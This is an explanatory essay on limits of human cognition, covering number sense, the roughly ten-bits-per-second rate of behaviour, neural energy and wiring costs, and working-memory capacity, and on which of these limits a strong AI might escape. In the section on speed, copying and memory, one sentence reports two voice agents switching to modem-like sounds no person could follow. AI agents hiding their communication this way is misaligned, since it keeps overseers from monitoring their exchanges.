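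The value 0.15 is a convenient choice, since measured values vary widely. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* gives 0.11 to 0.15 for educated adults, while Dell’Acqua and colleagues found an average of 0.20. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, pooled more than 68 studies and found values for young adults from below 0.10 to above 0.60. At 0.10, a person would compare 10 with 12 correctly 90% of the time, and at 0.60 only 58% of the time. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld think this much variation casts doubt on whether the tasks all measure the same thing.

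The formula also doesn't determine the form of the internal scale. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a version in which the signal follows the logarithm of the number and the noise stays constant. With w = 0.15, that version also gives about 80% for 10 against 12, so the two versions are hard to distinguish with ordinary comparison data.

Psychologists often describe the limit as the closest ratio people can tell apart. *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities* gives 1:2 for infants and 7:8 for adults. But the formula has no cut-off at 7:8, where a person with w = 0.15 would be right about 73% of the time. In *Successful discrimination of tiny numerical differences*, Sanford and Halberda (2023) looked for a point at which people are just guessing. Their 410 participants got nearly 60% right for 20 against 21 dots, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Spot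 Tiny Numerical Differences*, and 51.3% for 50 against 51. The second score is barely above chance, but with 56 trials per person the difference was statistically clear. A model with no cut-off fitted 398 of the 410 participants better than a model in which people give up below some ratio. Participants who saw both groups side by side, with half the total viewing time, scored 50.5% on the hardest comparison, which could have been luck.

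If there is no cut-off, the limit is soft, meaning that repeated looks can improve accuracy. Averaging over k looks divides the noise by √k if the errors are independent. A person would then need about 8,000 looks to tell 1,000 items from 1,002 with 80% accuracy (own calculation), which would take longer than counting them.

The Weber fraction falls sharply in infancy and more slowly afterwards. Maturation or experience with numbers could explain this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Numerical Cognition* reports that members of the Pirahã and Mundurukú, who have no verbal counting system, can tell two groups apart when the ratio between them is large, but do less well than numerate adults when the groups are closer in size. Number words and counting might sharpen the sense of number, but the entry also mentions motivation and practice at taking tests as possible explanations.

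### Thousands, millions and billions on a line

People seldom see a million of anything, so researchers use numerals to test people's sense of large numbers. They draw a line from one thousand to one billion and ask where one million goes. The right place is 0.1% of the way along, or one millimetre from the left end of a metre-long line.

The cognitive scientist David Landy and colleagues gave people tasks like this in 2013. Nautilus’ *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about half the participants did pretty well, while about 35% used what the researchers called a "segmented linear heuristic". These people put a million roughly in the middle of the line and spaced the other numbers evenly within each half, as if thousand, million and billion were equal steps.

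A million would also be in the middle of a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. Other numbers show the difference between the two patterns (own calculations):

| Number | Correct position | Logarithmic scale | Equal steps between names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

The people in Landy's 35% followed the last column, so the names of the numbers probably misled them. Later experiments found jumps near the boundaries between thousands, millions and billions, and suggest the habit is more common than the first study implied.

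Unfamiliar notation can also distort where people place much smaller numbers on a number line. In *Knowledge on the line* (Chesney and Matthews, 2013), adults were given numbers in unfamiliar formats, and their placements began to look logarithmic over ranges that adults normally place correctly. Uncertainty alone could produce such a curve, because someone unsure where a large number belongs can err a long way towards the middle but can't go past the end of the line.

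Putting a million in the middle of the line depends on what people know about the symbols, so by Pylyshyn's test this mistake isn't part of the mind's fixed architecture. Teaching people that a billion is a thousand millions, and what this means on a line, should correct it, but wouldn't help them see whether a tray holds 20 marbles or 22. People's impressions of quantity can persist even when they know the exact number. Bertamini describes an arrangement of six black and six white circles in which one colour looks more numerous, although anyone can see that each black circle has a white partner.

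### Spending precision where it pays

Efficient coding is the idea that the nervous system has limited precision and allocates it where it is most useful. Small numbers come up much more often than large ones, both in language and in the decisions animals make in the wild. The frequency of a number n falls roughly as 1/n², so a person needs to represent seven about 1/49 as often as one.

Suppose the visual system minimizes its average squared error, given these frequencies and a limit on the information it can use in one glance. To represent n exactly, it needs log₂(1/P(n)) bits, where P(n) is the probability of meeting n. That is about 0.7 bits for one, 2.7 for two, 4.7 for four and 6.7 for eight (own calculation). If the bits needed for a number fit within the limit, the system represents it exactly. For larger numbers, the best it can do is a spread of answers around the true number, with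 a width roughly proportional to that number. A single system would then produce both subitizing and Weber's law.

Psychologists have tried to measure this information budget in four experiments with 100 adults each. They flashed 1 to 15 dots on a screen, then covered them with visual noise. Three experiments varied how long the dots stayed visible, from 40 to 640 milliseconds, and the other varied the contrast. In the first experiment, the average participant took in about 49 bits per second up to a maximum of 4.2 bits, nearly enough for an exact four. At that rate, 40 milliseconds supplies only about two bits, and people made mistakes with small numbers at the shortest exposures. Individual budgets ranged from 2.8 bits, enough for two dots, to 5.7 bits, enough for five and nearly six. The experimenters removed the ten least accurate people from each group of 110, so the true average is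 probably a little lower. The budget model also fitted the answers much better than a model that applied Weber's law to every number from one upwards.

### Expectations change the precision

A person's apparent Weber fraction depends on the range of numbers they expect to see, which suggests that it isn't a fixed property of the person. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, showed 36 people clouds of dots for half a second each and paid them more for closer estimates. Participants knew in advance whether the number of dots would range from 50 to 70 (narrow), 40 to 80 (medium) or 30 to 90 (wide). When there were 60 dots, the standard deviation of their estimates was 4.2 in the narrow condition, 6.8 in the medium one and 8.4 in the wide one. Dividing by 60 gives apparent Weber fractions of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.14, so the fraction doubled from the narrow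 condition to the wide one.

Some of this is unsurprising, because a person who knows that the answer lies between 50 and 70 won't say 85. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford allowed for this, but models in which the internal noise did not depend on the range still fitted significantly worse. The noise also grew more slowly than the range. If it had grown in proportion, the first two conditions would have implied a standard deviation of 9.7 in the wide one, well above the actual 8.4. The noise seems to grow with about the square root of the range.

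In a second experiment, people saw five red and five blue numerals one at a time and chose the colour with the higher average. About 30 people saw numbers from 35 to 65, and about 30 others saw numbers from 10 to 90. Noise again grew more slowly than the range, this time roughly as the range to the power 3/4.

Both exponents follow from a simple trade-off. Suppose the brain can collect m signals about a number, each at cost c, and the numbers come from a range of width R. A single signal has to cover the whole range, so its error variance is proportional to R². Averaging m signals reduces this to R²/m. In the estimation task, the brain should therefore choose m to minimise

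R²/m + cm.

The best m is R/√c, which makes the variance R√c, so the standard deviation grows as √R. In the comparison task, an error is likely only when the two numbers are close together, which happens less often in a wide range. Precision is therefore worth less when the range is wide, and the quantity to minimise is R/m + cm. The best m then grows only as √R, so the variance, R²/m, grows as R^(3/2) and the standard deviation as R^(3/4).

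The same trade-off gives both exponents, which is impressive, although the experiments differed in their stimuli as well as their aim, since one used dots and the other numerals. Most earlier efficient-coding models fix the number of signals, which makes noise grow in direct proportion to the range, and the data from both experiments count against that. People also seem to limit the effort they put into learning what to expect. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (Heng, Woodford and Polania, 2020) found that people who compared groups of dots adapted to the numbers in the experiment, but as if they relied on a small sample of past examples.

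Prat-Carrabin and Woodford found that the spread of errors was largest near the middle of each range, whereas Weber's law predicts that errors grow in proportion to the number. Still, a model with a logarithmic scale fitted better than one with an even scale for about 88% of people in the estimation task and about 46% in the comparison task. People may be using a scale that suits everyday life, where small numbers are more common, even though every number in the experiment's range was equally likely.

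Precision that shifts with what someone has just learned to expect also fails Pylyshyn's test for fixed architecture. The resources a signal requires, or the residual logarithmic scale, may be fixed instead of w.

### One system or two

Many psychologists still think subitizing is a separate mechanism. In *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people whether a display had more red or more green dots. When the two colours appeared one after the other, people made no errors with one to four dots, whatever the ratio. When both colours appeared together, errors became more common as the two numbers got closer, as they do with large groups.

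The errorless result counts against the simplest single-system view, that Weber's law applies to small numbers as well as large ones. Vetter and colleagues leaned towards that view because their participants had a roughly constant Weber fraction from one to eight when they had no other task. They also cited an earlier estimate of about 25% for the Weber fraction. Five is 25% more than four, while six is only 20% more than five, so four would be the last number that people could easily tell from the next. But people would still make some errors with smaller numbers. Even with a lower Weber fraction of 15%, the standard formula gives about 9% errors for three against four.

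The budget account copes better, since it also makes small numbers exact. It can even explain why subitizing fails when two colours compete. If 4.2 bits have to cover two groups equally, each gets 2.1, which is too little for an exact two (own calculation). Supporters of a separate mechanism can point out that people who were good at comparing small groups one after the other were not reliably good at comparing large ones. With 16 participants, though, the correlation was 0.36, and the statistical test was inconclusive by the researchers' own standard. (A different proposal traces the limit of about four to the way a mind has to code objects if it is to generalise to new scenes.)

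A single system can produce a sudden change in performance. For example, the 32-bit floating-point format, a common way of storing numbers in computers, keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. Above that it can store only every second whole number, then every fourth, and so on, so rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the number, a pattern very like Weber's law.

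### A machine with a larger budget

If frequencies fall as 1/n², about 41 bits would be enough to represent any number up to a million exactly (own calculation). That is only ten times the human budget. It is also twice the 20 bits needed to write a million in binary, because a code that suits small numbers uses more bits for large ones. These bits would only represent the result, and the machine would still have to detect all million objects. If its camera were too coarse to separate them, it could only estimate the count, however many bits it had for the answer.

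A machine that counts with an ordinary register would show no ratio pattern at all, since it can tell 999,999 from 1,000,000 as surely as one from two. The pattern could return in a machine that has to economise, for example a robot that must judge many scenes per second on a small battery, particularly if small numbers matter to it more often. (Experiments on artificial networks can show whether training produces the pattern without anyone designing it.)

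Large reductions in the energy used per signal would bring much smaller gains in precision. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford describe a trade-off between accuracy and the energy neurons use to send electrical pulses, and a different material would need a different amount of energy. In their trade-off, the standard deviation depends on the fourth root of the energy per signal. A machine that used a ten-thousandth of the human energy per signal and gave accuracy the same weight would be only ten times as precise. Its Weber fraction would be 0.015 instead of 0.15, and it would correctly compare 1,000 with 1,002 about 54% of the time. To do much better, it would have to give accuracy more weight or count the items.

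## Limits that come from being made of neurons

Neurons are slow compared with the parts of a computer. A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and it needs about a millisecond to recover after each one, so it can't fire much more than 1,000 times a second. Most neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average only a few spikes a second. A computer chip's clock ticks several billion times a second. Spikes also travel slowly, at roughly 100 metres per second in the thickest insulated nerve fibres and about one metre per second in thin uninsulated ones. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second.

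A machine made of other materials could obviously be faster, but it is less clear how much of the slowness of human thought comes from slow neurons.

### Why brains don't just get bigger

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the energy they burn at rest, and 65% in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Communication between neurons accounts for 80% of the cortex's energy use. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a higher estimate, that communication in the cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. The two estimates probably rest on different definitions of communication and computation, but in both, communication uses most of the energy.

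A larger brain would need more energy, and a baby's head has to fit through a birth canal that can't easily widen in an animal that walks upright. Even if evolution solved both problems, the wiring would take up too much room. Signals in a larger brain have further to go, and to arrive on time they need thicker axons, the fibres that carry spikes from one neuron to another. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its spikes by only about 40%, so speed grows roughly as the square root of width. If every distance in a brain doubled, spikes would have to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time, so axons would have to be four times as wide. They would also be twice as long, so each would take up 4² × 2 = 32 times its old volume in a brain with only eight times the volume (own calculation), leaving less room for the neurons they connect.

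Real brains are a compromise. Larger species have thicker axons, though not thick enough to make up for the extra distance signals travel, and their brains have more specialised areas with relatively few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this specialisation is mostly a way of coping with the wiring problem rather than a sign of greater intelligence.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would also be noisier. Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that open to let charged atoms through. Heat alone can open a channel. A stiffer channel would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open when needed, so neurons use loose channels and rely on large numbers of them. If each of N channels is open half the time at random, the number open typically varies by about 1/√N of its average, which is 1% for 10,000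 channels and 10% for 100. A thin axon has room for few channels. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres across, a single channel opening by accident can trigger a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire about six accidental spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100.

Still, brains can differ greatly in how many neurons they fit into a given mass. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates neuron size increases very little with brain size. Humans have about 100 billion neurons in a 1.4 kg brain, while a rodent with that many would need a brain of about 45 kg. Laughlin himself doubts that brains have a hard limit on what they can do, and expects diminishing returns instead.

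### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to measure how fast a whole person is. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. For a fast typist who copies out English at 120 words per minute, the sum is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The last factor is only about one bit per character because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. A keystroke chosen at random from 26 letters and a space would carry log₂ 27 ≈ 4.8 bits. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply if they have to type random characters. Ten bits correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so the string of letters a typist produces in the next second is one of about 1,000, as Meister explained to The Transmitter.

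Zheng and Meister get similar figures for tasks that don't depend on the speed of anyone's fingers:

| Task | Information taken in | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 bits/s |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 bits/s |
| Memorising a page of binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 bits/s |

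These results come from champions. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, and a pack of cards has 52!, or about 2²²⁶. The highest rates in the survey, for reading, speech and recognising objects, are between 28 and 50 bits per second.

The senses take in far more. One cone, a cell in the eye that responds to coloured light, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about six million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister divide a billion by ten to get a ratio of 100 million, which they think may be "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

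### What the estimate leaves out

The ratio is less mysterious than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The sensory figure is a capacity, and neighbouring cones mostly send nearly the same signal. The behavioural figure counts only the information that matters to the task, after everything predictable has been removed. Machines produce large ratios too. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister describe, took in a photograph of 1.2 million bits and assigned it to one of 1,000 categories, which is about 10 bits. That ratio of 120,000 (own calculation) doesn't mean AlexNet was slow, since its whole job was to pick a category. The puzzle is why people can't go much above ten bits per second even when a task rewards it.

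Speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts its sounds but only about 13 if one counts its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). This threefold difference is small compared with a factor of 100 million, but it makes ten bits per second a rough figure.

A more serious objection concerns movement. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister in a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise. They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view engages most neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting what it takes to stand and walk would raise the rate enormously, though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Angle, in *The Speed of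 Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that just describing a person's posture as it changes takes about 465 bits per second. (Angle writes for Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and has an interest in high data rates.)

Zheng and Meister exclude variations that don't affect the task, such as whether a typist strikes a key in 91 or 92 milliseconds. This works well for typing, but staying upright is also a task, and some differences in posture affect it. How many of Angle's 465 bits should count depends on how many other postures would have worked equally well, which can't be determined from a description of the posture alone. Zheng and Meister's estimate is therefore fairly reliable for deliberate choices but doubtful for the body as a whole.

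*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface, so a brain with new outputs might do better. The cube example makes this less likely, because people take about as long to inspect the cube as to turn it.

### A slow mind made of faster parts

Slow or noisy neurons are unlikely to cause the ten-bit limit, because a single neuron can carry that much information. A spike carries about two bits, so a neuron in the cortex that fires five times a second transmits as much as the whole person does. Some nerve fibres from the eye can mark the arrival of a stimulus to within a millisecond. In one experiment, the activity of single neurons in a monkey's cortex distinguished two stimuli as precisely as the monkey could. The brain also doesn't seem to have many duplicate neurons, since even a small stroke in the visual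 cortex can destroy sight in part of the visual field.

Zheng and Meister trace much of the gap to serial processing, which means handling items one at a time. The eye and the visual cortex work on thousands of patches of an image in parallel. But people have to finish choosing one action before they start choosing the next, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. *Artificial Stupidity* mentions a related bottleneck, the attentional blink, in which people briefly fail to notice new things. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could think 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but he called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

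A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain these limits. One realistic model of a brain circuit that makes simple decisions needs only 2,000 neurons. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies, and a single fruit fly can navigate, court and fight.

If every neuron were replaced by an electronic part that did the same job 1,000 times faster, the person could in principle make decisions at 10,000 bits per second, but still one at a time. This swap test suggests that the rate depends on the material and the restriction to one task on the architecture. Zheng and Meister accordingly predict that someone with a high-bandwidth brain implant would still communicate at about ten bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

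The material could still be responsible indirectly. Decisions combine goals, memories and perceptions from different parts of the brain, and long connections are the most expensive kind, so wiring costs may have favoured a single narrow channel. Nobody has shown this. Zheng and Meister offer an evolutionary explanation instead, that nervous systems first evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. On that account the restriction comes from having one body, and a machine that controlled many bodies would have no need of it. (The way a mind codes what it knows, so that it can generalise, may also force it to handle few things at once.)

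### Are trade-offs part of intelligence?

Evolved brains stay smaller to save energy, and their axons stay thicker to be reliable. The writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel think any intelligence has to make such trade-offs. Kaura quotes and disagrees with both of them in the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kelly says of everything made or born, "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He also asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at or near the limit of intelligence. Hoel compares mental abilities to sliders that are mostly linked, so raising one lowers others. He points to savants, who excel at one thing and may struggle with much else, and expects specialists to outcompete any general intelligence.

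Hoel's principle takes its name from the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which show that no method of prediction beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, any rule that guesses the third bit of a three-bit string from the first two will be right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. But this average gives patternless worlds as much weight as orderly ones. In a world where bits usually repeat, guessing a repeat is better than guessing a change. A mind loses nothing by doing badly in worlds it will never encounter, so the theorems don't show that humans are near any limit in this one.

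Kaura mainly argues that human brains use much of their capacity for things a machine doesn't need, such as keeping a body alive and getting along in a group, where being liked can help a person more than being right. A machine could give up these abilities and use the resources for reasoning. It could also switch between styles of thinking, which would make some trade-offs temporary. For example, if a good memory interferes with creativity, a machine could adjust the balance for each task, which a person can't do.

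Kaura also points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which isn't what we'd expect if improving one ability made another worse. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems, because abilities could compete for resources within each brain and still rise together across people, if some brains have more resources overall. Similarly, people with big houses tend to have expensive cars, even though spending more on a house leaves less money for a car.

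The comparison with money also shows why trade-offs don't imply a human-level ceiling. Kelly and Hoel are probably right that a mind with a fixed budget can't be the best at everything, but a machine doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. With a budget a thousand times larger, it could be better than humans in every field, even if it lost in each one to a specialist machine with the same budget.

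### Speed, copying and memory

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, thinks AI could be substantially better than people at two things experts do: recognising patterns and simulating what might happen next. There are limits to prediction, but he sees no reason to assume people are close to them. He also uses Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence: systems that are faster than a human mind, systems that combine many smaller intellects, and systems that think in a better way.

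Speed is the most direct advantage of a change of material. According to Zheng and Meister, machines that play the video game StarCraft in tournaments against people must slow their actions to a human rate. But a faster mind learns faster only when feedback comes quickly. Sotala explains that expertise takes practice with good feedback, and cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions, in which chess masters perform well and parole officers badly. A machine running 1,000 times faster could play 1,000 times as many games of chess against itself, but it would have to wait as long as anyone else to learn whether a prisoner it had released reoffended.

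Copying what another machine has learned would let a machine skip the practice. A person who took in ten bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 GB. A typical American home connection, at the 262 million bits per second that The New York Times reports, could transmit that in two minutes (own calculation). People have to pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration, but a machine could copy everything it had learned to an identical machine at once. Transferring one skill to a machine with a different design would be harder, because the two might not store knowledge in the same way.

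Separate machines still need a shared code to communicate, as Xie and Alanwar point out, but the code doesn't have to be one that humans can understand. They describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow.

Storage is a less clear advantage for a machine. Zheng and Meister put the upper limit of the brain's capacity at about 50 TB, based on 10¹⁴ connections with five bits each. *Evolution of the human brain* estimates 1.25 TB, but even that is over 300 times what a person could take in over a century at ten bits per second. If the ten-bit figure covers most learning, people die long before they fill their memory. It may not cover unconscious learning, for the same reason it may not cover walking. A machine would gain more from taking information in quickly and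 recalling it exactly than from having more storage.

### What a new material would change

Some of these limits would not apply to a machine. It does not have to fit through a birth canal, and its designers can start again from scratch, whereas evolution has been limited to neurons for over half a billion years.

A strong AI would still have limits on speed, noise and energy, but at different levels. Its signals could travel about two million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres, but no faster than light, so a very large machine would still have delays. Transistors have a noise problem like that of ion channels. When the newest transistors measured 22 nanometres, Scientific American's article on the limits of intelligence warned that a single boron atom could make a transistor of about 10 nanometres unpredictable. Engineers can postpone such problems with new designs, but small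 switches will always be more vulnerable to chance than large ones.

A better material could probably do far more computation than a brain does with 20 watts, but no material could do an unlimited amount. Rewriting one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules in any material. At that minimum, 20 watts could rewrite 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, according to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026). *Artificial Stupidity* reports an estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the same power could rewrite about 67,000 bits for each operation (own calculation).

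A new material would not by itself remove the restriction to one task at a time, or the need to divide fixed resources between abilities. But greater speed could make the one-task restriction matter much less. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster could switch between hundreds of recorded conversations so quickly that it would seem to follow them all at once, as a computer with a single processor seems to run many programs. It would have to remember its place in every conversation, though, and a working memory the size of a human's could keep track of only a few.

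## Why a mind that generalises may hold few items at once

Most people can repeat about seven random digits, and after a glance at some coloured squares they can remember the colours of about four. The same people have tens of thousands of words in long-term memory, so it is odd that they can hold so few new items at once. One explanation is that this limit comes with the ability to generalise, in which case a strong AI might have it too.

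### Miller's seven and Cowan's four

The psychologist George Miller made the limit famous in 1956 as "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for about four. (Digits give a higher figure partly because people group them or repeat them under their breath.)

Miller was more interested in how often the same number turned up. *No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, returns to three tasks that puzzled him. Two are repeating a list from memory and judging how many dots are on a screen. In the third, a listener learns a set of tones numbered in order of pitch, then hears them one at a time and gives the number of each. However many tones there are, the answers carry only about 2.5 bits of information, as much as perfect identification of five or six tones (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). The limit also hardly changes when the tones cover a wider range of pitch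 (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, *A tradeoff between generalization and perceptual capacity in recurrent neural networks*). So the similarity of neighbouring tones can't be the whole explanation.

Miller couldn't find a common cause for the two limits and suspected that the matching sevens were a coincidence. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits of information, so seven digits carry about 23. An English word carries about 10, so seven words carry about 70. Memory seemed limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, while the identification of tones seemed limited in bits.

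### Slots, shared resources and energy

Psychologists still disagree about why working memory is so small. *Précis of Resource Depletion and Recovery in Human Memory* (Popov, 2021) lists three kinds of explanation: memories decay with time, interfere with one another, or draw on a limited resource.

The resource might be a set of slots, so that a memory with four slots would hold four objects well and a fifth not at all. Or it might be continuous and shared among all the objects, so that each extra object makes the memory of the others a little less precise. People show signs of both. Their errors rise steeply after three or four objects, but their precision falls steadily as objects are added. *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits* (2026) describes a model that combines the two ideas. It has a fixed number of reference points, but each remembered object depends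 on several of them and each point helps represent several objects, so there is no fixed number of places for objects.

Some theorists trace the shared resource to energy, because the brain uses more energy to maintain a more precise code. If they are right, the limit depends partly on the substrate, and a machine with more power could escape it.

Frankland and colleagues accept that the brain's resources are finite but doubt that this explains such a severe limit, given how much people can store for the long term. They argue that the limit comes from the need to generalise to new things, which requires overlapping codes that are easy to confuse, and that the confusion gets worse as the mind holds more items.

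### Why generalising needs overlap

Suppose a mind has to represent coloured squares, with 256 possible colours and 256 possible positions. It could use a conjunctive code, which has a separate codeword for each of the 65,536 combinations, such as "this red in this corner". Or it could use a compositional code, which has 256 codewords for colours and 256 for positions, 512 in all, and represents each square with one of each. If the squares could also have 256 sizes, the compositional code would need 768 codewords and the conjunctive code about 16.8 million.

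A compositional code is also much quicker to learn. A learner shown random squares would need to see more than 700,000 of them to see every combination of colour and position, but fewer than 2,000 to see every colour and every position separately (own calculations). Once it had seen each colour and position, it could represent a combination it had never seen.

Minds also generalise by giving similar codes to similar things. Someone who has been poisoned by red berries should probably avoid orange ones, and this is easier if the codes for red and orange are similar. Frankland and colleagues call such codes semantic. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed, as a universal law, that a person's tendency to treat two things alike falls exponentially with the distance between them in that person's mental space.

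Dubova and Sloman (2026), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, challenge the assumption that minds generalise by simplifying. Keeping or even adding details can work as well as simplifying, and sometimes better, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026). This doesn't refute the claim about overlap, because two detailed codes can overlap as much as two simple ones. But Frankland and colleagues compare codes of a fixed length, and a mind with spare capacity could use a longer code.

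### Why overlap causes confusion

Compositional codes can be ambiguous when a mind represents several items at once. If it represents a red square and a blue circle by activating its codes for red, blue, square and circle, it would activate the same codes for a blue square and a red circle. Keeping track of which features belong together is the binding problem. People sometimes get it wrong and report an illusory conjunction, such as a red circle that was never there. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using such errors as a diagnostic, because a system that makes them, and makes more when items share features, is probably processing compositional codes in parallel.

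Seven colours can be paired with seven positions in 7! = 5,040 ways. Recording the correct pairing takes only 12.3 bits (own calculation), so the binding problem has more to do with forming the right links quickly and keeping them apart than with a shortage of storage.

Semantic codes cause confusion even when the links are right. Frankland and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items, each coded as a string of 1,000 bits. They measure the distance between two codes by the number of bits that differ. The farther apart the two closest codes are, the more bits can flip by accident before one item looks like another.

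They take the largest possible value of this smallest distance from the Singleton bound, a result in coding theory. If every two codes differ in at least d bits, then deleting d − 1 bits from each still leaves them all different. The bits that remain must be able to write 1,000 different strings, which takes about 10 bits, so

d ≤ 1,000 − log₂ 1,000 + 1 ≈ 991.

Now suppose the items lie along a line of similarity, like shades from black to white. The codes at the two ends can differ in all 1,000 bits, but the other codes have to fit evenly between them, so neighbours differ in only about 1 bit (1,000 / 999). For example, the first code could be all zeros, the second could start with one 1, the third with two 1s, and so on.

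If each bit flips with probability 0.001, an average of one bit flips per 1,000-bit code. A code is certain to be decoded correctly only if the number of flips is less than half the smallest distance between codes. For the codes on the line, a single flip can cause an error, so the chance of an error is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Both figures in this comparison are too high. No binary code of this size can reach the Singleton bound. In any one bit position, at most about half of all pairs of codes can differ, because the most even split is 500 zeros and 500 ones. The average pair therefore differs in at most about 500 bits, and the closest pair can't differ in more bits than the average. This limit is the Plotkin bound, and some codes reach it. In the 63%, every flip is counted as an error, but most flips fall far from the place where the ones change to zeros, and a decoder that picks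 the nearest code would ignore them. It would make a mistake only about 0.3% of the time (own calculation).

The contrast remains after the corrections. If the codes differ by at least 500 bits, at least 250 bits would have to flip to cause an error, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. But an error rate of 0.3% among 1,000 items is far too low to explain a limit of seven items. The example shows that similarity makes codes more prone to error, but the limit of seven must have another cause.

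Spreading the items over more dimensions would separate the codes again. For 10,000 items and 1,000 bits, about 14 dimensions bring the smallest distance between codes close to the Singleton bound. But each dimension then has only about two values, which leaves hardly any similarity to generalise from.

### A world of 65,536 items

Frankland and colleagues get the small number from a simulation with 65,536 items, one for each pair of values on two dimensions, which they label colour and position. They gave a program two tests. In the similarity test, it had to choose which of two items was closer to a third, called the probe, on one dimension. In the identification test, it received one feature of an item and had to pick that item out of a set. The program stored both features of each item together, so it had no binding problem.

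The simulation varied how widely similarity spread from each value to its neighbours. When it hardly spread, the program identified items from a set of 256 almost perfectly, which amounts to 8 bits, but did badly on the similarity test. As the spread widened, the program did better on the similarity test but became much less accurate at identifying items. At the spreads that worked well for generalisation, its identifications conveyed at most about 3 bits, however large the set. Frankland and colleagues summarise the limit as about 2.5 bits, or roughly seven items.

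They also built a neural network that links features by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. It remembered the colours of up to three or four squares almost perfectly and then got rapidly worse, as people do. Its precision also declined gradually as the number of squares grew, so a single mechanism reproduced both the evidence for slots and the evidence for a shared resource. The same design conveyed about 2.5 bits of information when identifying tones, whether the range of pitches was narrow or wide, and counted up to three dots with few errors.

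However, the capacity of such a network depends on its size, and for unrelated patterns it grows in proportion to the number of units. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes a different design, in which a working memory adds several long lists of numbers together and separates them later. It assumes that lists of 10,000 numbers allow about ten items, and notes that this capacity grows nearly in proportion to the length of the lists. Lists of a million numbers would then allow about a thousand items. Overlap between the codes would reduce these figures, but it wouldn't obviously limit them to seven.

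### Would an exact match escape?

In their draft, Frankland and colleagues claim that the trade-off limits "any finite information processing agent" and propose calling it Miller's Law. The abstract of the latest version of *No Coincidence, George* describes the trade-off only as a potential explanation for a range of human limits. The wider claim matters more for strong AI because it would mean that no change of material or architecture could remove the limit.

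A lot depends on how the simulated program chooses an item. It doesn't pick the one most similar to the probe. It picks each item with a probability proportional to its similarity. If the right item has similarity 1 and each of its n − 1 rivals has similarity s, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + s(n − 1)).

When the similarity s is 0.135, which is quite low, the program is right 88% of the time with two items, 55% with seven, and only 7% with a hundred. It makes these errors even with almost no noise, because the rule requires it to choose the wrong item some of the time.

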